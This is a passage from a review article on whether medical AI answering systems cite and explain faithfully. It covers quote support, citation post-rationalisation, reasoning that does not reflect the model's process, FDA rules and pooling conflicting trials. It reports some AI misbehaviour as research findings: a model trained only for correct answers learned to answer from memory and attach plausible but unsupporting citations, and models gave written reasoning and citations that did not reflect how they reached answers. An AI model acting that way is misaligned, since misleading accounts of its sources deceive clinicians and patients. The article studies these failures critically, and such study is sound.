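One unsupported addition was a starting date for aspirin in pregnancy. Claude Opus 5 advised telling a woman about low-dose aspirin, 81 mg daily from 12 weeks of pregnancy, to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure. The quote gave the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not the 12 weeks. A doctor would have to open the guideline to find out whether the starting date came from there or from the model's memory.

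An addition like this is probably harmless if the guideline says the same thing a few lines later. Overstating the strength or scope of a source's claim is rarer but more worrying, because the answer then differs from the source, and quoting more of the source would not fix that.

Long sentences explain part of the gap between models. More than half of Claude Opus 5's quoted claims ran to 35 words or more, and longer sentences contain more details that a quote must support. But GPT-5.4 also did better on sentences of similar length. Its quotes fully supported 81% of its claims under 25 words, compared with 59% for Claude Opus 5.

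### How far to trust these results

The judge was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the fourteen models in the test. To check it, two of the paper's authors labelled 70 claims without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with it 91% and 89% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other.

Whenever the two annotators disagreed with the judge, they were more lenient. Of the 30 claims that the judge had marked as partly supported, one annotator gave full marks to four and the other to five. If the same proportion of all Claude Opus 5's partly supported claims deserved full marks, its score would rise from 37% to about 46%. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, but the judge seems to have been a little strict.

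Two other models also judged all the answers. GPT-5 mini gave similar verdicts (kappa 0.79). Grok 4.3 was stricter (kappa 0.65) and found full support for 66% of GPT-5 mini's quoted claims, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Flash had found it for 79%. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.4 still scored well ahead of Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. Zhang and colleagues found no sign that a judge favoured its own answers. The results also varied between runs. Claude Opus 5 scored 43% in each of two repeats, which was higher than its main result.

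The effect of changing the instruction is a bigger reason for caution. Asking for short quotes naturally produces incomplete ones. When the instruction asked for quotes that supported every point, the rate of full support among quoted claims rose by 11 percentage points on average, and the quotes became about 27% longer. Some of the models' apparent failure therefore came from a badly worded request, but even then Claude Opus 5 fully supported only 54% of its claims.

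In other respects the test was easy. Each question came from a guideline section known to contain the answer, but clinicians often ask questions that no guideline section answers. The guidelines covered only heart disease and closely related conditions. GPT-4o had transcribed their figures and tables, so an "exact" quote from a table would have repeated any transcription error. Zhang and colleagues also stress that full support doesn't make a claim correct, complete or safe.

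### What improves support

The missing text was usually in the sections the model had read, so the simplest remedy is for the system to search those sections before showing the answer. It could then add any supporting text it finds to the quote, and delete or flag any claim for which it finds none. Another option is to choose the quotes before writing the answer, as Kovács and colleagues do, so that the answer contains only what the quotes support.

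In *MedCite*, Wang and colleagues tested a second search for citations. The model first answers from retrieved documents and cites them as it writes. The system then searches PubMed again for each statement, has the model choose among the results, and combines the new citations with the old ones. With GPT-4o, citation recall on BioASQ questions rose from 54% to 85% and precision from 57% to 84%, while the accuracy of the answers stayed the same. The gains were similar on PubMedQA. A citation from the second search can support a statement even though the model didn't use that source to write the answer.

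The second search worked better when it began with exact keywords. With Llama-3-8B, keyword search gave a citation recall of 78%, compared with 66% for search by meaning. For a claim about chlorotoxin, search by meaning returned a paper on calitoxin, a different poison. Finding support for a particular sentence apparently requires more literal matching than finding documents on a topic.

Systems can also check an answer after writing it. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* proposes dividing a long answer into single facts so that a system can trace and correct each one. Checking every fact in millions of answers would be expensive with a large model, so Jin and colleagues built Med-V1 with only three billion parameters. On five sets of medical claims, it was about 73% accurate, roughly the same as GPT-5.

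The reference labels partly explain why this result looks poor. Two annotators reviewed 200 of Med-V1's apparent mistakes and judged that about 70% were acceptable verdicts or involved badly worded claims. For example, one claim listed four treatments for post-traumatic stress disorder, and the source covered two of them. The official label was neutral, but Med-V1 called it partial support. Reasonable people can disagree about whether a source supports a claim, so no checker is likely to score 100%.

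A more thorough remedy is to change what models learn. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to search medical sources and answer questions using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. When they rewarded only correct final answers, average accuracy rose from 70% to 75%, but the share of claims with no citation, or with one that didn't support them, rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. The model had learned to answer from memory and attach a plausible citation.

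Chen and colleagues then changed the reward to this:

*R* = *a* × *g* + λ₁*f* + λ₂*v* + λ₃*c*

Here *a* is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The gate *g* is 1 if every claim gets enough support from its own citations and 0 otherwise, so a correct answer with one unsupported claim gets no reward for being correct. The term *f* rewards stronger support and becomes a penalty if any claim fails. The term *v* rewards searches that return relevant text, and *c* is a penalty that grows with the number of searches. Without *c*, the model could collect many passages and cite many for each claim to raise the chance that one fits. The λs set how much each term counts.

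With this reward, the share of unsupported or uncited claims fell to 4.7%, and accuracy stayed at 75%. The score for covering the evidence that physicians had listed as necessary rose from 58.7 to 82.6 out of 100. This matters because a model could avoid unsupported claims by saying very little.

The result is encouraging, but it comes from one small model, and GPT-4o was still more accurate, at 84%. The training also rewarded nearly the same thing the test measured. A separate model did the final grading, so MedAgent-R1 is less likely to have merely learned to score well with one particular checker. Doctors did not check the 4.7% by hand.

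### When the source is dangerous or absurd

All these methods assume that an answer should follow its source. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when it shouldn't. Byron Wallace co-authored both this paper and the 2021 criteria.

The study started with 203 questions based on Cochrane reviews, each accompanied by reports of the relevant randomised trials. A typical question asks whether, given these trials, an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. The researchers then replaced the treatment throughout the question and the reports with a made-up word such as "blirbex", an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a dangerous substance such as mustard gas. This produced 809 altered cases. Nine models answered them with and without the trial reports, and could always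 reply that the answer was uncertain.

Without the reports, the models were more likely to answer "uncertain" when the treatment made no sense. With the reports, they gave much the same answers as for the real treatments, and none refused. Asking them to be sceptical helped only a little, and every model still chose "uncertain" less than 13 percentage points more often for the altered treatments than for the real ones. Telling the models they were experienced clinicians made no difference.

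The models' written reasoning seldom mentioned a problem. When the treatment was a dangerous substance and the models had the reports, up to 80% of the outputs raised no concern. Some models explained the problem away, including one that suggested a SIM card might be a flat material that the body could absorb. In a few cases a model objected, for example by pointing out that nobody would use cocaine as part of an HIV treatment.

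Mo and colleagues also examined how one model, Qwen2.5-7B, internally represented the word "toaster" in trial reports where it had replaced the treatment. The model first represented the word as an ordinary object, but after about six mentions the representation looked like that of a medical treatment. This shift did not occur when "toaster" appeared as often in random sentences from other trials.

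The study doesn't show that models would advise patients to inhale mustard gas. The models were asked what the studies found, and "lower" may be the right answer even if the studies are nonsense. Accepting "blirbex" is also reasonable, because the name of a real drug introduced after a model's training ended would be just as unfamiliar. The models tested, such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are no longer the best available. Still, a doctor who read that heroin improved an outcome would expect at least a warning, and the models rarely gave one.

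Instructing models to rely on their training over their sources would be a bad solution. Medical advice changes, and a model that rejected every document that contradicted its training would keep recommending outdated treatments.

Mo and colleagues tried two milder remedies on two small models. They either had another model flag implausible evidence in advance, or had the model first answer from memory and then see its own answer alongside the evidence. Both remedies made the models slightly more cautious, but the models still tended to follow the evidence, even when told in the prompt what was wrong with it. Mo and colleagues conclude that the solution probably has to come from training. They do not say exactly where a model should stop following its source, and they doubt that there is a clear line.

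A system can avoid part of the dilemma by separating what a source reports from what the doctor should do. If a document describes a trial in which mustard gas lowers blood pressure, the system should state that the document reports this result, warn that mustard gas is poisonous and that the text is probably corrupt, and give no recommendation.

Real cases will be less obvious than mustard gas. Suppose that an error in converting a file turns "200 mg" into "200 g". The model copies the dose, the quote matches the stored text exactly, and the judge finds full support. Every check in *Verifiable by Construction* would pass a dose a thousand times too high. To catch it, a system needs a check that doesn't depend on the same document, such as a comparison with the dose limits in a drug database. Since the models in Mo and colleagues' study tended to carry on after a warning, this check should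 be able to block the answer. If the two sources disagree but neither is obviously wrong, the system should show the doctor both, because the unexpected dose may come from a new guideline.

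## Transparency about how an answer was chosen

An answer can accurately report a respectable source and still mislead because of what the system left out. In the sleeping pill example, an answer that quoted the flawed review perfectly but omitted the large trial would pass every check on its citations. The doctor can notice the omission only if the system discloses that it found the large trial and set it aside, or that it never searched where the trial was.

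A transparent system would disclose what it searched, which studies it used or set aside, and what rule it followed in choosing them. Systematic reviewers already report all this, but an ordinary reference list shows only the studies that were included.

### What a system can disclose

Some disclosures help a clinician who has only a minute to read them, while others mainly help an auditor, such as a hospital safety team, a regulator or a researcher investigating why a system went wrong.

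| Disclosure | What a clinician can learn in a minute | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Documents searched | That the search covered UK guidelines up to June, so a trial from July will be missing | The full list of documents and editions |
| Query | Whether the system searched for patients over 65 or for all adults | The exact search text, in order to repeat the search |
| Ranking rule | Whether guidelines come before single trials | The score of every document |
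| Results set aside | That the system found nine trials and left out three because they were in children | The reason for each exclusion |
| Step from evidence to conclusion | Which finding led to the advice | Every intermediate step and calculation |
| Model | Very little | The exact version and settings, in order to reproduce a mistake |
| Who pays | Whether the maker of a recommended drug advertises on the site | Contracts, and whether advertised drugs appear unusually often |

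The query is probably the most neglected of these. Sultana and colleagues' system dropped the child's age when it rewrote a question about a child with asthma, and a doctor who saw the new query would have noticed at once. A document's score would mean nothing to most doctors, but an investigator may need it to explain why an old guideline outranked a new one.

All these disclosures have to describe what the system really did. Language models can write a plausible account of how they reached an answer, complete with references, and the account may have little to do with the process.

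### Citations added afterwards

Suppose a model learned the dose of nitrofurantoin in training. It writes the dose, then looks through the passages that the search returned and cites the NICE summary because it gives the same dose. The link works and the passage supports the dose, but the model would have written the same dose without it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalisation. They count a citation as faithful only if the document supports the statement and influenced the model to write it.

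For a single dose, it hardly matters whether the system took its answer from the cited source or found the source afterwards. If NICE gives the dose, the doctor can rely on NICE either way. *MedCite* deliberately uses a second search to add citations after the answer has been generated.

When an answer depends on weighing evidence, it matters more whether the model consulted that evidence before answering. A model that answers first and looks for support later will tend to cite documents that agree with it, and a reader will assume that it also considered those that disagree. A new guideline may then change the references without changing the advice. Details that the model recalls from memory can also be wrong. Chen and colleagues give the example of a system that finds a guideline and correctly recommends a heart drug, but justifies the choice by recalling that the drug reduced events by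 38%, when the trial found 14%. A doctor who believed the larger figure might monitor the patient less closely.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model Cohere trained to give cited answers, for post-rationalisation. They asked it real users' questions that Wikipedia can answer, giving it five passages for each. They took a short phrase the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", pasted it onto the end of another passage and asked again. If a model cites passages for their meaning, adding a stray phrase should not change its citations.

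The model repeated the original phrase in 63% to 70% of the new answers. In those answers, it cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but the model had not cited it before, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. Because the researchers altered these passages to get the model to cite them, the 57% does not estimate how many ordinary citations are post-rationalised.

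Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control using the same passages without the pasted words. In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. When Khan and Bhuyan pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the episode instead, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

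This happened to between 9% and 15% of the cited sentences on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and to 3% on a set based on other web pages. The control also showed that a high citation rate can be misleading. When the pasted words went into a passage that the model had already cited for another sentence, the model cited that passage somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time. Without the pasted words it did so every time, because Khan and Bhuyan had picked passages it already cited. Wallat and colleagues had no such control, so their 55% for this kind of passage is hard to interpret.

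Both experiments show that a model can cite a passage for its wording rather than its meaning. They do not show that the answers came from memory, since the model may have read about Ledger in the right passage and then attached the wrong citation number. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that a model citing the doctored passage could simply be following the instruction to use the passages, because the pasted words do appear there.

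Evidence from inside a model supports the same conclusion. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) traced which components of Llama-3.1-8B determine whether it attaches a citation, by copying internal values from one run of the model into another and observing what changed. Whether the model attached a citation depended heavily on shallow cues, such as the same name appearing in both the answer and the passage.

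Abbas, Zia and Windridge (*Cited but Unused*, 2026) tested more directly whether a model answers from memory. They took a number that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, usually a year, changed it in every passage and asked again. A model that repeats the false year must have read it in the passages. But when they changed the year of the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, for example, a model still answered 1977, which it must have remembered, and cited three of the passages.

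Across six small open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the classifiable claims came from memory. The rate depended on how implausible the false number was. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 16.3% when the year was changed by more than a century, but 4.6% when it was changed by two to five years. Rejecting an impossible date is reasonable, so the smaller changes give the fairer estimate. Ignoring memory altogether is no better. One model followed its altered passages and answered that the first iPhone came out in 1967.

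The four larger models attached citations to 89% to 100% of the claims they had remembered, about as often as to claims they had read. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing about where a claim came from by seeing that it has a citation. Abbas and colleagues also found that small programs that check whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at picking out the remembered claims. They attribute this to models choosing passages that agree with their claims, but their test is poor evidence for that explanation. They had removed the true year from every passage, so a careful reader would have seen the mismatch that the programs missed. In ordinary use, the remembered fact and the passage usually agree, so there is usually no mismatch to see.

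Comparing the model's confidence with and without the passages worked somewhat better than checking whether the passages supported its claims. But at most 45% of the claims this method flagged came from the model's memory, so most warnings would have been false alarms. The method also needs probabilities that the makers of leading commercial models do not release.

These experiments used general knowledge and mostly small models, so the percentages are not a reliable guide to current medical products. Within the Qwen family, the rate generally rose with size, from 1.2% in the smallest model to 13.3% in the largest, but Abbas and colleagues tested nothing above 14 billion parameters. The medical evidence is indirect. For example, Kim and colleagues found signs that GPT-4o often answered from memory.

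Training models to give correct answers does not seem to help. Khan and Bhuyan compared Qwen2.5-7B with three search systems that other researchers had built from it by rewarding correct answers. None of the three followed the pasted words significantly less often than Qwen2.5-7B, and one followed them slightly more often on one set of questions. The same kind of reward made citations clearly worse in the medical system that Chen and colleagues trained. The results are compatible because Chen and colleagues measured support and let their system search for itself, while Khan and Bhuyan gave every model the same passages.

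### Written-out reasoning

Many models write out a chain of steps before answering. Like citations, these steps can be sensible without having produced the model's conclusion, though a doctor will naturally read them as the reasons for the answer.

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) altered clinical details in medical exam questions and checked whether the written reasoning changed. One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and Llama-3.1-8B gave reasoning that led to acetazolamide. When the researchers replaced "acute" with "chronic", the model's reasoning still discussed acute mountain sickness, and its answer stayed the same.

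Researchers tested 14 models and could read the reasoning of 11. When they changed a patient's age or sex, changed the severity of a condition, or turned a positive finding into a negative one, these 11 models neither mentioned the change nor altered their answer 72.9% of the time on average. Damaging the reasoning halfway through, or asking for an answer without any reasoning, made almost no difference to accuracy.

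The 72.9% figure needs careful interpretation because keeping the original answer was usually right. Two clinicians reviewed 197 altered questions and judged that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them. A doctor might also not mention a change of age that made no difference. The mountain sickness example is more troubling, because the model wrote about a condition that was no longer in the question. Most of the models whose reasoning Xu and colleagues could read had only seven to nine billion parameters, and stronger models may follow such changes better.

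According to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), Afolabi and colleagues removed reasoning steps one at a time and found that only about 10% of removals changed the model's answer to a medical question. Those changes were about as likely to improve the answer as to harm it. This probably understates the role of reasoning, since a good argument can still hold without one step if another makes the same point. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that in clinical decision support, explanations for correct answers often had less influence on the answer than explanations for wrong ones. One possible reason is that a model can recall some correct answers without working them out.

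A doctor can still check written reasoning as an argument. If a model advises against a drug because the patient's kidneys are failing, the doctor can look up whether that is a good reason. But sound reasoning is weak evidence that the system considered the patient's details, so it should not reassure an auditor.

### FD-SCoPE: showing the query that chose the evidence

Letting ordinary software carry out the step that the user sees is one way to make an explanation match the process. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called FD-SCoPE that does this. It answers questions about a single table of 159 trial records on immune checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that help the immune system attack tumours.

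A doctor might ask which bladder cancer trials published in 2018 or later enrolled more than 500 patients. A language model splits the question into conditions on disease, year and enrolment, and the system matches each one to the spellings used in the table. The model then writes a database query, and software runs it. The user can see the query and the trials it selected. If the model left out the condition on year, the user could see that in the query. Because the query is what selected the trials, it cannot be an explanation invented afterwards.

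Some questions require facts that the table implies but does not record, such as which molecule a drug blocks. For these, the model writes a rule, for example that nivolumab is a PD-1 inhibitor, and may turn it into a short program. The system tests the program on up to six sample rows and accepts it if at least 85% of its results match the model's own.

Roy Choudhury and colleagues compared FD-SCoPE with other methods that used the same language model:

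| Test | FD-SCoPE | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 140 clinician-style tasks: correct | 100% | 97.9% |
| 1,500 questions about recorded facts: exactly the expected answer | 58.9% | 55.2% |
| 1,500 questions about unrecorded facts: exactly the right trials | 84.3% | 76.6% |
| The same 1,500 questions: every row correct | 67.0% | 59.1% |

The system got its perfect score on the easiest test, which used tasks that the researchers generated from templates. The harder tests show that a transparent system can still be wrong quite often. On questions about unrecorded facts, it found 99.3% of the relevant records, but about one in ten of the records it returned were irrelevant.

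The benefit of a query is clearest when compared with having a model read the whole table and pick the trials itself. That method returned exactly the right trials for only 46.1% of the questions about unrecorded facts and missed about one relevant record in ten. Roy Choudhury and colleagues regard a missing trial as a more serious error than a wrong label. A reader can catch a wrong label by comparing it with the entry beside it, but can't tell from the results that a trial is missing.

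For 299 of the 1,500 questions, the model worked out the missing facts row by row without a program, so the stated rule may not describe how it reached them. Few doctors can read a database query, so most would need a version in plain English.

When an expert corrects an answer, FD-SCoPE can also save a rule and reuse it. In a simulation, corrections to 299 questions raised its score on 1,201 others from 77.9% to 84.9%. But on 17 questions about one class of drugs, the score fell from 100% to 5.9% because the system applied a rule meant for something else. A person can at least read and remove such a rule, which is much harder to do with behavior encoded in a model's parameters.

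No clinician used the system in the study, and the corrections came from the reference answers. The system also declines requests for clinical advice, so it can list the trials of a drug but cannot help decide whether to prescribe it. Most medical literature is prose that nobody has sorted into a table, but a general answering system could still borrow part of the design. Such a system already filters by date, study type or age group, and it could show those filters even if a language model writes the final summary.

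### Advertising, licensed journals and unnamed models

Advertising funds OpenEvidence, the most widely used of these products. It is free for doctors, and drug and device companies buy short video advertisements matched to what a doctor searches for, according to eWeek's *‘ChatGPT for Doctors’ Startup OpenEvidence Secures $12B Valuation*. *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA* (Stenlund, 2026), drawing on the *Financial Times*, puts expected advertising revenue for 2026 at $400 million to $500 million.

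Earlier figures are less clear. MedCity News' *Thunderstruck By OpenEvidence’s $12B Valuation?* (2026) describes $100 million as a revenue run rate (recent revenue projected over a year), eWeek describes it as revenue for 2025, and Stenlund describes it as the value of advertising deals booked by the end of 2025. All three describe advertising as the main business.

None of this shows that advertisers influence the answers. An advertisement could still influence the doctor, who might watch a video about one migraine drug just before reading a balanced comparison of five. To test whether advertising affects the answers, a researcher could compare how often the system recommends a drug before and during its advertising campaign. That would require campaign dates, which the company could give to an auditor. A clinician needs something simpler, such as a label stating that the maker of a recommended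 drug is a current advertiser.

Some other companies charge their users. Sacra, which researches private companies, compares OpenEvidence with UpToDate, whose publisher charges about $500 per user, and with Doximity, a network for doctors that gets 80% of its revenue from advertising. Subscriptions remove the advertiser's interest, but a publisher that sells a reference tool still has a reason to favour its own articles.

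Licensing agreements could also skew which journals a system cites. OpenEvidence has an agreement with *JAMA* and has had one with the *New England Journal of Medicine* since February 2025, according to Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm. Access to full articles should improve answers. But if a system holds full text from some journals and only abstracts from others, it has many more passages from the licensed journals to match with a question. It could cite those journals more often for that reason alone, even if a better trial appeared elsewhere. Doctors therefore need to know which sources the system can read in full.

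Outside descriptions of how a product chooses its answers can also be unreliable. Contrary Research writes that OpenEvidence does not answer when the research is inconclusive. Yet EvidenceGrade has a letter grade for answers based on case reports or laboratory studies, which are seldom conclusive.

A company may also decline to name the language model behind its product, or replace the model without telling users. A doctor loses little by not knowing the name, but if the model may have been replaced, a hospital that tested the product in March cannot tell whether its results still hold in September. A dated version number in each answer would solve most of this problem, even if the company kept the model's name secret.

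### What the law requires

In the United States, transparency can determine whether software needs to meet the rules for medical devices. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software that supports clinical decisions from those rules if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, which can include studies and guidelines.
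3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

In its nonbinding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains how it interprets the conditions. To meet the fourth, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it relies on and how well it performed in clinical studies. The FDA also recommends that the software identify its sources, such as a guideline with its date or version, and point out missing information about the patient.

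One of the FDA's examples is software that ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies. The developer would explain how it selected the studies, summarise the strength of each one and give the basis for the ranking. The FDA also advises developers to start with the information most important to the decision and make further detail available, which suits the different needs of clinicians and auditors.

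The FDA issued an earlier final version of the guidance in 2022, which Fulmer and Paulsen (2022) presented to the industry that October in *Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software*. The agency published a revision on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note that the FDA made the 6 January changes without asking for public comment, and that its commissioner presented them as a way to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation.

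Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software for time-critical decisions still does not meet them. The law firm Covington explains in *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) that the FDA moved this limit from the third condition to the fourth because a professional in a hurry may be unable to review the basis for the advice. The FDA has not defined which decisions are time-critical, which leaves considerable doubt about whether a tool that emergency physicians use between patients would qualify.

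Many literature-based systems could plausibly meet the four conditions, since the FDA's examples include software that gives professionals reference information about a disease or matches a patient's details to guidelines. But the fourth condition concerns what the developer intends. The FDA notes that some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation in practice, but the condition does not require proof that doctors actually review it. Citations added after the software makes a recommendation also fit the condition badly, because they let a doctor check whether the recommendation has support but are not its basis.

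The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices. A tool that only answers general questions from the literature may not count as high-risk. Doctors in the EU and the UK cannot currently use OpenEvidence because the company has withdrawn from both, according to Stenlund, who does not give a reason.

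## Conflicting evidence: what to resolve and what to show

Studies disagree on whether vitamin D prevents falls in older people. People who took it with calcium fell less often, but in a trial of one large dose a year, those who took it fell more often. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) uses these findings to test how language models weigh medical evidence. Both results may be right, because the studies tested different treatments. Telling a doctor that vitamin D with calcium may prevent falls, while a large yearly dose may cause them, is more useful than saying, accurately, that the evidence is mixed.

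A system therefore needs to work out why its sources disagree before it decides what to tell the doctor. Most disagreements have one or more of these causes:

| Cause | Example | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Different patients, doses or outcomes | Vitamin D with calcium, and one large dose a year | Resolve it by reporting each finding with the people and treatment it applies to |
| Unequal quality | The flawed review of the sleeping pill, and the trial of 3,000 people | Resolve it in favour of the better evidence, and say why |
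| Older against newer | Two editions of one guideline | Resolve it in favour of the current edition |
| Chance | Two similar trials, only one of them statistically significant | Resolve it by pooling the results |
| Different judgements about the same data | Two guideline panels that weigh a benefit and a harm differently | Show both, starting with the one from the doctor's region |
| A document against the model's memory | A file that gives a dose a thousand times too high | Check a third source, and show the disagreement if that does not settle it |

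Two guideline panels can agree on every number and still give opposite advice. The invented headache drug, for example, has a probable benefit and an unknown risk to the liver. One panel might recommend it because bad headaches ruin lives, while another might advise against it because older drugs have a longer safety record. Better searching cannot settle this because the panels disagree about which risks are worth taking, and a system that gives only one panel's advice without saying so makes that choice for the patient.

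When two sources disagree, choosing the newer one is reliable only if they are editions of the same document. A small new trial does not outweigh a large older one, so a system that always uses the newest paper will sometimes replace better evidence with worse.

### Spinal manipulation for headaches

In 2021, Kell and colleagues used the example question "Should spinal manipulations be used to treat headaches?" They imagined a search that returns three systematic reviews from 2011, one favourable and two inconclusive, so their mock-up of a good answer gives no advice.

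The favourable document is in fact a practice guideline, Bryans, Descarreaux and colleagues (2011), *Evidence-Based Guidelines for the Chiropractic Treatment of Adults with Headache*. Bryans and colleagues wrote it for a project of Canadian chiropractic organisations, and seven of its nine authors are chiropractors. One of the inconclusive reviews is Chaibi, Tuchin and Russell (2011), *Manual therapies for migraine*. The other, by Posadzki and Ernst, is about cervicogenic headache, which starts from a problem in the neck. The documents look different once they are sorted by the kind of headache:

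| Kind of headache | The guideline | The review |
|---|---|---|
| Migraine | Manipulation improves it | Manipulation might work as well as two standard preventive drugs, but the trials are too weak for a firm conclusion |
| Cervicogenic headache | Manipulation improves it | Results are mixed, and the only trial that allowed for placebo effects was not positive |
| Tension-type headache | The evidence for manipulation alone is equivocal | Neither review covers it |

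Much of the conflict disappears when the evidence is separated by type of headache. The two inconclusive reviews cover different patients, one those with migraine and the other those with cervicogenic headache, so they should not be counted together against the guideline. Each differs from the guideline only on how strong the evidence is, since neither concludes that manipulation does not work. There is no conflict on tension-type headache, because only the guideline covers it, and it is also inconclusive.

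The migraine trials justify the review's caution. Chaibi and colleagues count four trials of manipulation, but two of the papers report the same Australian trial, the second with results from 20 months later. Everyone in that trial received some hands-on treatment of the neck, and the groups did not differ significantly. An American trial of 218 people compared manipulation, the drug amitriptyline and both together, but had no placebo group.

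Only the third trial, of 127 people, compared manipulation with an inactive treatment. Migraine frequency fell by 42% with manipulation according to the review's text (35% according to its table) and by 17% with the inactive treatment. Patients can usually feel whether their neck is being manipulated, so expectation may explain part of the difference. Peter Tuchin, who led this trial, also co-wrote the review, which gave the trial 59 out of 100 for quality, the highest score it gave. Anyone who discounts the guideline because chiropractors wrote it has a similar reason to discount the cautious review.

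Later research on cervicogenic headache agrees more closely with the guideline. Chaibi and Russell's *Manual therapies for cervicogenic headache* (2012) concluded only that manipulation "might be" effective, partly because just one study had an untreated control group. *Clinical effectiveness of manual therapy*, a 2014 update of a British evidence report, describes a review in which six of nine trials favoured manipulation and three found no significant difference. In *The effectiveness of manual and exercise therapy on headache intensity and frequency*, Bini, Hohenschurz-Schmidt and colleagues (2022) pooled the trials with a low risk of bias and found moderate-quality evidence that manipulation works better than a sham treatment. A system that still answered "uncertain" because of the 2011 review would be out of date.

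The evidence on tension-type headache has changed less. A 2019 guideline also found it limited, according to *Chiropractic Management of Adults with Cervicogenic or Tension-Type Headaches*.

The newest review, *Effects of Spinal Manipulation and Dry Needling on Headache and Migraine* (Maroto-García, Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues, 2026), is not the most useful one, because it combines different kinds of headache and adds a second treatment, dry needling, in which a therapist inserts fine needles into tender muscle. Its conclusion is favourable, although four of its 13 trials found no significant difference in pain or sensitivity. A doctor with a migraine patient cannot tell from that conclusion whether manipulation would help.

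A good answer in 2026 could therefore give more guidance than the mock-up did. It could include the findings that manipulation probably helps cervicogenic headache, may help migraine, and has an unclear effect on tension-type headache, and cite the best source for each. It would also need to cover the risks of neck manipulation, which are missing from the conclusions that Kell and colleagues quote.

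### When pooling helps and when it misleads

Some conflicts come only from chance. Suppose two similar trials test a drug for preventing strokes. The relative risk is the risk of stroke on the drug divided by the risk on placebo, so a value below 1 favours the drug. It is 0.80 in the first trial (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.98) and 0.85 in the second (0.68 to 1.06).

The two results are almost the same, and pooling them gives 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96). The first is statistically significant and the second is not, because its interval includes 1. A system that reads only the conclusions will therefore report one trial in favour and one against, even though the results do not really conflict.

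Now suppose that the two trials had found 0.70 (0.55 to 0.89) and 1.05 (0.85 to 1.30). A reviewer can pool these in the same way, by taking logarithms and giving more weight to the more precise trial. The standard error of each result is the width of its interval on the log scale divided by 3.92, and the weight *w* is 1 divided by the square of the standard error:

| | Log of relative risk | Standard error | Weight |
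|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | −0.357 | 0.123 | 66 |
| Second trial | 0.049 | 0.108 | 85 |

The pooled log is the weighted average:

(66 × −0.357 + 85 × 0.049) / (66 + 85) = −0.129

Converting back gives a relative risk of about 0.88, with an interval of 0.75 to 1.03. Based on this figure, the answer would be that the drug has no clear effect.

To see whether chance could explain the gap between the trials, the reviewer calculates *Q*, which adds up each trial's squared distance from the average, multiplied by its weight:

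*Q* = 66 × (−0.357 + 0.129)² + 85 × (0.049 + 0.129)² ≈ 6.1

If only chance separated the trials, *Q* would on average equal the number of trials minus one, which here is 1. I² is the share of *Q* above that level:

I² = (*Q* − 1) / *Q* = (6.1 − 1) / 6.1 ≈ 84%

So roughly 84% of the variation between the results seems to come from something other than chance, such as different patients or doses.

The pooled average doesn't show this disagreement. If 10 in every 100 people on placebo have a stroke, the first trial suggests that the drug reduces the number to 7, while the second suggests 10.5. The pooled figure is 8.8, which may not describe either group of patients. If the first trial enrolled people with high blood pressure and the second did not, an answer of "no clear effect" could lead clinicians to withhold the drug from people it helps. A random-effects model, which assumes that the true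 effect varies between trials, gives 0.86 (0.58 to 1.28), a wider interval that reflects the disagreement but doesn't explain it.

I² depends on the size of the trials as well as on how far apart their results are. With the same relative risks but a quarter as many patients, *Q* would fall to about 1.5 and I² to about 35%, so a low I² can mean that the trials were too small to reveal a disagreement. With only two trials, I² is also very imprecise, and any difference between the trials, such as blood pressure, age or dose, could explain why their results differ. A system should therefore show both results beside the average and describe any explanation as a guess until another trial tests it.

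### Two papers from one trial

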